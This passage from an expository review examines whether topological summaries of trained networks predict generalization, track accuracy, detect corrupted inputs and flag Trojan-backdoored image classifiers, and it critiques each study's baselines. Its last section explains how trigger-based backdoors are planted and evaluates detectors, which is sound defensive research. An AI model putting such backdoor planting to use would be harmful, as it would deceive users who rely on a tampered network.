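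The result also depends on what the measure is tested against. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can make their mistakes on entirely different images, and so disagree on 20% of the images despite having equal accuracy. A test based on accuracy would penalize a measure that correctly distinguishes them. The 45 pairs also come from only ten networks, each appearing in nine pairs, so one unusual network can affect much of the ranking.

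### A reporting checklist

A comparison between trained networks is easier to trust if the paper does the following:

- **Size:** give the number of nodes and edges in each graph, and the widths and number of layers.
- **Density:** state the rule for keeping edges and repeat the analysis at several densities.
- **Scale:** say what the weights or distances were divided by, and check the result with a percentile or with ranks.
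- **Symmetry:** multiply each ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a random positive factor, divide its outgoing weights by the same factor and recompute the summary. If it changes by more than it does between seeds, choose a canonical scaling and describe it.
- **Diagrams:** name the distance and the dimensions it covers, and say how short and infinite intervals were treated.
- **Noise:** report the distance between networks that differ only in their seed.
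- **Overlap:** show the correlations between the measures before combining them, and average over components instead of adding them up.
- **Baseline:** try to separate the same networks by their number of weights and by the distribution of weight sizes.
- **Inputs:** when comparing activations, give the number and source of the inputs and the values in both directions.

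## Testing whether a summary predicts behaviour

Someone deciding whether to use a network wants to know, for example, whether it will be accurate on new data, whether a given input is unlike anything in the training set, or whether somebody has tampered with the weights. A structural summary is useful here if it helps predict the answers better than a simpler measure does, on networks that weren't used to choose or fit it.

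A good score on unseen networks can be misleading. Suppose half of a collection are shallow networks whose accuracy drops by 20 points on average between training data and new data, and half are deep ones whose accuracy drops by 5. Within each half, the drops have a standard deviation of 2 points. A summary that reveals only a network's depth would then explain 93% of the variation in the drops (an R² of 0.93), but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two deep networks. Differences in training time can inflate a score in the same way, and may have done so with the Pythia snapshots.

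A predictor can also score well without learning anything general if it is tested on near-copies of the networks it was fitted to. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) examined a collection of networks that other researchers had used to predict this loss of accuracy. The variance of this loss of accuracy was about a hundred times smaller between runs that differed only in seed than across the whole collection, so a predictor that has seen one run can get another run with the same settings nearly right.

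The studies below use fairly small networks, mostly image classifiers. The closest equivalents for language models are the error detectors built on attribution graphs and the link between the small-world index and reasoning. Both results could still have simpler explanations.

### Predicting the generalization gap

The generalization gap is a network's performance on its training data minus its performance on new data. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, tried to predict it from a functional graph. Each node was the average output of one filter, and the distance between two nodes depended on how strongly they correlated across the training images. The researchers followed the loops through a Vietoris–Rips filtration and fitted a simple formula:

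predicted gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃,

where λ is the loops' average lifetime and μ is the average midpoint between birth and death. Loops at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), for example, give λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.4. Networks with longer-lasting loops tended to have smaller gaps (an average correlation of −0.76), and networks with later midpoints had larger ones (0.82).

The predicted test performance was wrong by an average of 8.5 percentage points for recognizing objects, 5.5 for recognizing facial movements and 4.6 for labelling every pixel of a picture. Corneanu and colleagues describe these predictions as equal to using a labelled test set. That is far too generous, because testing a network that is right 80% of the time on 15 labelled images would give an average error of about 8 points. When the researchers fitted the object-recognition formula on three of the four datasets and tested it on the fourth,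 the average errors ranged from 4.8 to 22.5 points.

They ran no non-topological baseline, although the amount of training data was an obvious one. They trained each design on 100%, 50% or 30% of the data to get a wider range of gaps, and networks trained on less data usually have larger gaps, so the amount of data might have predicted much of the variation by itself. The method also still needs some test data, because fitting the formula requires networks whose gaps are already known.

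*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) compared topology with strong rival predictors. The researchers used networks from two of the eight tasks in a 2020 contest on predicting generalization, choosing the two that were public from the start. These included 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of these networks had too many neurons for persistent homology, so the researchers sampled 3,000 neurons at a time, favouring the most active, and combined 20 samples per network.

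They fitted linear formulas to half the networks and tested them on the other half, repeating this with different splits. They did the same with the measures that had won the contest:

| Method | What it measures | R², CIFAR-10 | R², SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpex | How consistently the network represents each class | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | How well the network copes with altered training images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
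| BrAIn | A graph of how the network represents its inputs | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Topology | Births and deaths of components and loops | 0.56 | 0.93 |

(A negative R² means that always predicting the average gap would have worked better.)

Topology came second on both tasks, but these are its best scores among 33 combinations of summary and dimension, and a different combination was best on each task. The combination that was best on SVHN scored 0.37 on CIFAR-10, behind BrAIn. The best summaries used the average and spread of all births and deaths. Summaries that concentrated on the longest lifetimes did worse, which goes against the habit of treating short-lived features as noise.

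The SVHN score of 0.93 may come largely from differences in depth. When Ballester and colleagues plotted the summaries, the networks formed distinct clusters by number of convolutional layers, and they note that depth strongly influences the gap. Among networks of the same depth, later and less varied deaths went with smaller gaps, so the summaries may contain some information beyond depth. But the researchers didn't test depth as a predictor on its own, so it isn't clear how much the summaries add.

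### Following accuracy without any data

Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, compute a persistence diagram of the weight graph after every training step and add up the distances between successive diagrams. They build the diagrams in the same way as Pérez-Fernández and colleagues, and the calculation uses neither test nor training images. On three image datasets and a collection of news articles, the running total followed validation accuracy closely, with average correlations above 0.8. The few low correlations came from extreme settings, such as a very high learning rate, where the network failed to learn properly.

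A running total of distances can only rise, and it levels off as training slows down. Accuracy usually rises and levels off too. Suppose a network's accuracy at five checkpoints is 60%, 80%, 88%, 91% and 92%, and its weights move 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units in the intervals leading up to those checkpoints. The total movement is then 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31 units, which has a correlation of 0.995 with accuracy even though calculating it involves no topology.

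Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues describe comparing the diagrams with validation accuracy but not with the movement of the weights themselves, which would have been the natural baseline. A correlation within one training run also can't show whether accuracy has levelled off at 60% or at 95%. The result is better evidence that the diagrams stop changing when learning stops than that they measure generalization.

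### Fifty-six numbers about the weights

Simple statistics of a network's weights can predict its accuracy very well. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 networks of one small convolutional design, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. Each network had 4,970 weights and biases. They chose the learning rate, dropout and other settings at random, and trained only one network, with one seed, for each combination of settings.

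They then described each network by 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same for the biases. A standard prediction method based on decision trees learned from half the networks and predicted the test accuracy of the rest:

| Information given to the predictor | R² across the four datasets |
|---|---|
| 56 statistics, computed layer by layer | 0.984 to 0.993 |
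| All 4,970 weights and biases | 0.970 to 0.989 |
| Seven statistics for the whole network | 0.908 to 0.955 |
| Training settings, without the weights | 0.918 to 0.935 |

Shuffling the weights within each layer would ruin a trained network but leave all 56 numbers unchanged. These numbers contain almost no information about what the network computes, but they predict accuracy because different training runs leave different traces in the weights. The study didn't include a topological summary, but it provides a baseline for one. A topological summary of the weights should predict accuracy better than these statistics before anyone credits its success to the arrangement of the weights.

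Many of the networks had learned nothing and scored about 10%. This made accuracy easier to predict, and some of the high R² comes from recognizing these failed runs. The networks also hardly overfitted, so the experiment tested predictions of accuracy, not of the generalization gap.

The predictors transferred fairly well from networks trained on one dataset to networks trained on another, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.80. They were less reliable on 216 much larger networks. On these, a predictor that used only the last layer's statistics had rank correlations with test accuracy between 0.28 and 0.59, depending on width. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy gave correlations between 0.64 and 0.83.

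### The dimension of a training path

Another line of work applies persistent homology to the path a network's weights take during training. Each training step gives a new list of weights, which is one point in a space with one dimension per weight. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) relates the generalization gap to the point cloud's dimension, which need not be a whole number.

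The calculation uses the cloud's minimum spanning tree. If the points lie along a line, adding more barely changes the tree's total length. If they fill a square, quadrupling their number roughly doubles the length. When the length grows in proportion to nᵐ for n points, the dimension is 1/(1 − m). This gives 1 for the line, where m = 0, and 2 for the square, where m = ½. In theory, the gap should be smaller when the path has a lower dimension.

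*Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) proposes a version that measures the distance between two points on the path by averaging the difference between their losses on the training examples, rather than by comparing the weights themselves.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested both versions against the weight norm. They trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes (the number of examples used at each step), continued for 5,000 steps after the networks had converged, and computed rank correlations with the gap:

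| Network and task | Dimension, distance between weights | Dimension, difference in loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Seven layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Five layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 |

The norm had the strongest relationship with the gap every time, but it isn't a general rule for judging networks. A large norm went with a large gap for house prices and a small gap for images.

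On the image tasks, the learning rate divided by the batch size had correlations between −0.95 and −0.98 with the gap. The researcher chooses this ratio rather than measuring it in the trained network. These correlations suggest that the training settings affect both the dimension and the gap, and so make the two look related.

To check this, Tan and colleagues compared networks with the same batch size after removing the effect of the learning rate. In the five-layer MNIST networks, the correlation for the weight-distance version stayed high, at 0.63, only at the smallest batch size. At the other five it was between −0.08 and 0.22 and not statistically significant. In the five-layer house-price networks, the loss-based version had correlations between −0.49 and −0.67 at four of six batch sizes, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But in the seven-layer MNIST networks, the loss-based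 version kept a significant positive correlation at every batch size, so the learning rate doesn't fully explain the correlation.

The researchers also deliberately produced networks that generalized badly, by training them first to memorize random labels and then on the correct ones. Both versions of the dimension should have been higher for these networks than for ordinary ones. They were higher for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but lower for a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for the five-layer network on MNIST. When the researchers varied a network's width instead, neither version tracked the generalization gap. A user who didn't know how a network had been trained therefore couldn't tell from its dimension whether it generalized well.

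### Detecting corrupted images

Predicting the gap shows how well a network will do on data like its training data, but the data may change in use, for instance when a camera gets dirty. *Topological Uncertainty* proposes a way to detect such changes from the activation graph. For each layer, the method sorts the weights of the maximum spanning tree and measures how far this list is from the average list for training images of the predicted class. A large distance suggests that the input activates the network in an unfamiliar way.

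Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with deep graph persistence, which they also applied to activation graphs, and with two non-topological methods. One uses the softmax outputs, which are the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. The other, MAGDiff, uses all the edges in the last layer's activation graph instead of only those in a spanning tree.

They trained plain layered networks and corrupted the images at several strengths. For each image, a method produced ten numbers, one per class. The researchers then compared a batch of corrupted images with a batch of ordinary ones, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each number, and counted the corruption as detected if any p-value fell below 0.05/10 = 0.005. With this rule, false alarms should occur in at most about 5% of ordinary batches. The table gives the percentage of corrupted batches detected when each contained 100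 images:

| Dataset and corruption | Softmax | MAGDiff | Topological uncertainty | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 65 | 51 | 37 | 79 |
| MNIST, uniform noise | 48 | 39 | 21 | 65 |
| MNIST, blacked-out pixels | 67 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| MNIST, blur | 7 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise | 43 | 33 | 16 | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, uniform noise | 29 | 21 | 9 | 32 |
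| Fashion-MNIST, blacked-out pixels | 35 | 43 | 43 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST, blur | 10 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 19 | 38 | 31 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 5 | 13 | 10 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, blacked-out pixels | 37 | 50 | 59 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 12 | 18 | 9 | 11 |

Deep graph persistence did best in eight of the table's 12 rows, softmax in three and MAGDiff in one. Topological uncertainty beat softmax in only five rows. Some of the differences have little practical use. For example, on blurred Fashion-MNIST images, the detection rates of the three methods based on activation graphs hardly exceed the false-alarm rate. The table leaves out rotated and enlarged images, which deep graph persistence detected less well than the other methods did.

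Most of the improvement over topological uncertainty comes from standardizing each layer. That change alone raised topological uncertainty's detection rate on MNIST from 37% to 75% with Gaussian noise and from 21% to 58% with uniform noise. The full method also uses paths through the whole network. This more structural part of the method added only a few points, bringing the rates to 79% and 65%.

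None of the four methods uses the images directly, though some corruptions would be much easier to detect that way. The corners of an MNIST image are nearly always black, so noise there would be obvious from the pixels alone. Comparing the four methods with simple pixel statistics would show whether a user needs the network's activations to catch this kind of corruption.

### Detecting hidden backdoors

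An attacker can also change the network instead of its inputs. In a Trojan attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images the wrong label. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger but misclassifies images that contain it. For example, it might classify a 9 with a small white mark in the corner as a 0. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the attack, so a structural test could be especially useful.

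Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, searched functional graphs for signs of a backdoor. They trained 70 clean and 70 tampered ResNet-18 networks on MNIST, and gave every network a mixture of clean images and images with triggers. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − ρ, where ρ is their correlation. In the tampered networks, components merged at shorter distances on average, and the longest-lasting loop lasted longer. Both differences were statistically significant.

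The most persistent loop in a tampered network often included an edge between a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer, which was rare in clean networks. The researchers call this edge a shortcut and suggest that early neurons detect the trigger, which is small and simple, and that late neurons depend heavily on them to change the prediction. The link between shortcuts and backdoors is only a correlation, though, and they didn't report switching off these neurons to see whether the backdoor stopped working.

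A defender wouldn't normally have images with the trigger. For a more realistic test, Zheng and colleagues took a few clean images and changed one pixel or small patch at a time to produce enough inputs for the correlations. They summarized each network's diagrams with 12 numbers and trained a classifier on networks that they knew to be clean or tampered:

| Networks | Number | Accuracy | AUROC |
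|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 140 | 85% | 89 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 120 | 87% | 97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 93% | 97 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 84% | 93 |

The topological method clearly outperformed three published detectors and a classifier that received the correlations directly, none of which had an AUROC above 81.

The correlation baseline was weaker than it could have been. A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 correlations, which is far too many inputs for a classifier trained on about 100 networks. A fairer baseline would also use about a dozen numbers, such as the average correlation and the strongest correlation between distant layers. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the loops matter or whether any good summary of the correlations would work.

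The tampered networks in these tests also all used the same shape of trigger, and half the networks were tampered with. If only one network in 100 had a backdoor, a detector that correctly classified 87% of tampered networks and 87% of clean ones would flag about nine tampered networks and 129 clean ones in every 1,000.

Results were weaker on networks from TrojAI, a US government competition in which the triggers were random polygons. For ResNet-50, the topological method had an AUROC of 87, compared with 62 for the best rival method, and an accuracy of 77%, compared with 63%. For DenseNet-121, its AUROC was 69, compared with 63, but its accuracy was 62%, one point below the best rival's. The researchers left one rival method at its default settings and tuned another on only 200 networks to save time, so the rival methods may be capable of better results. They did not test the competition's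 third design, Inception-V3.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the shortcut finding and calls the method highly competitive. It says the method could be applied to other types of network, but describes validation only on image classifiers.
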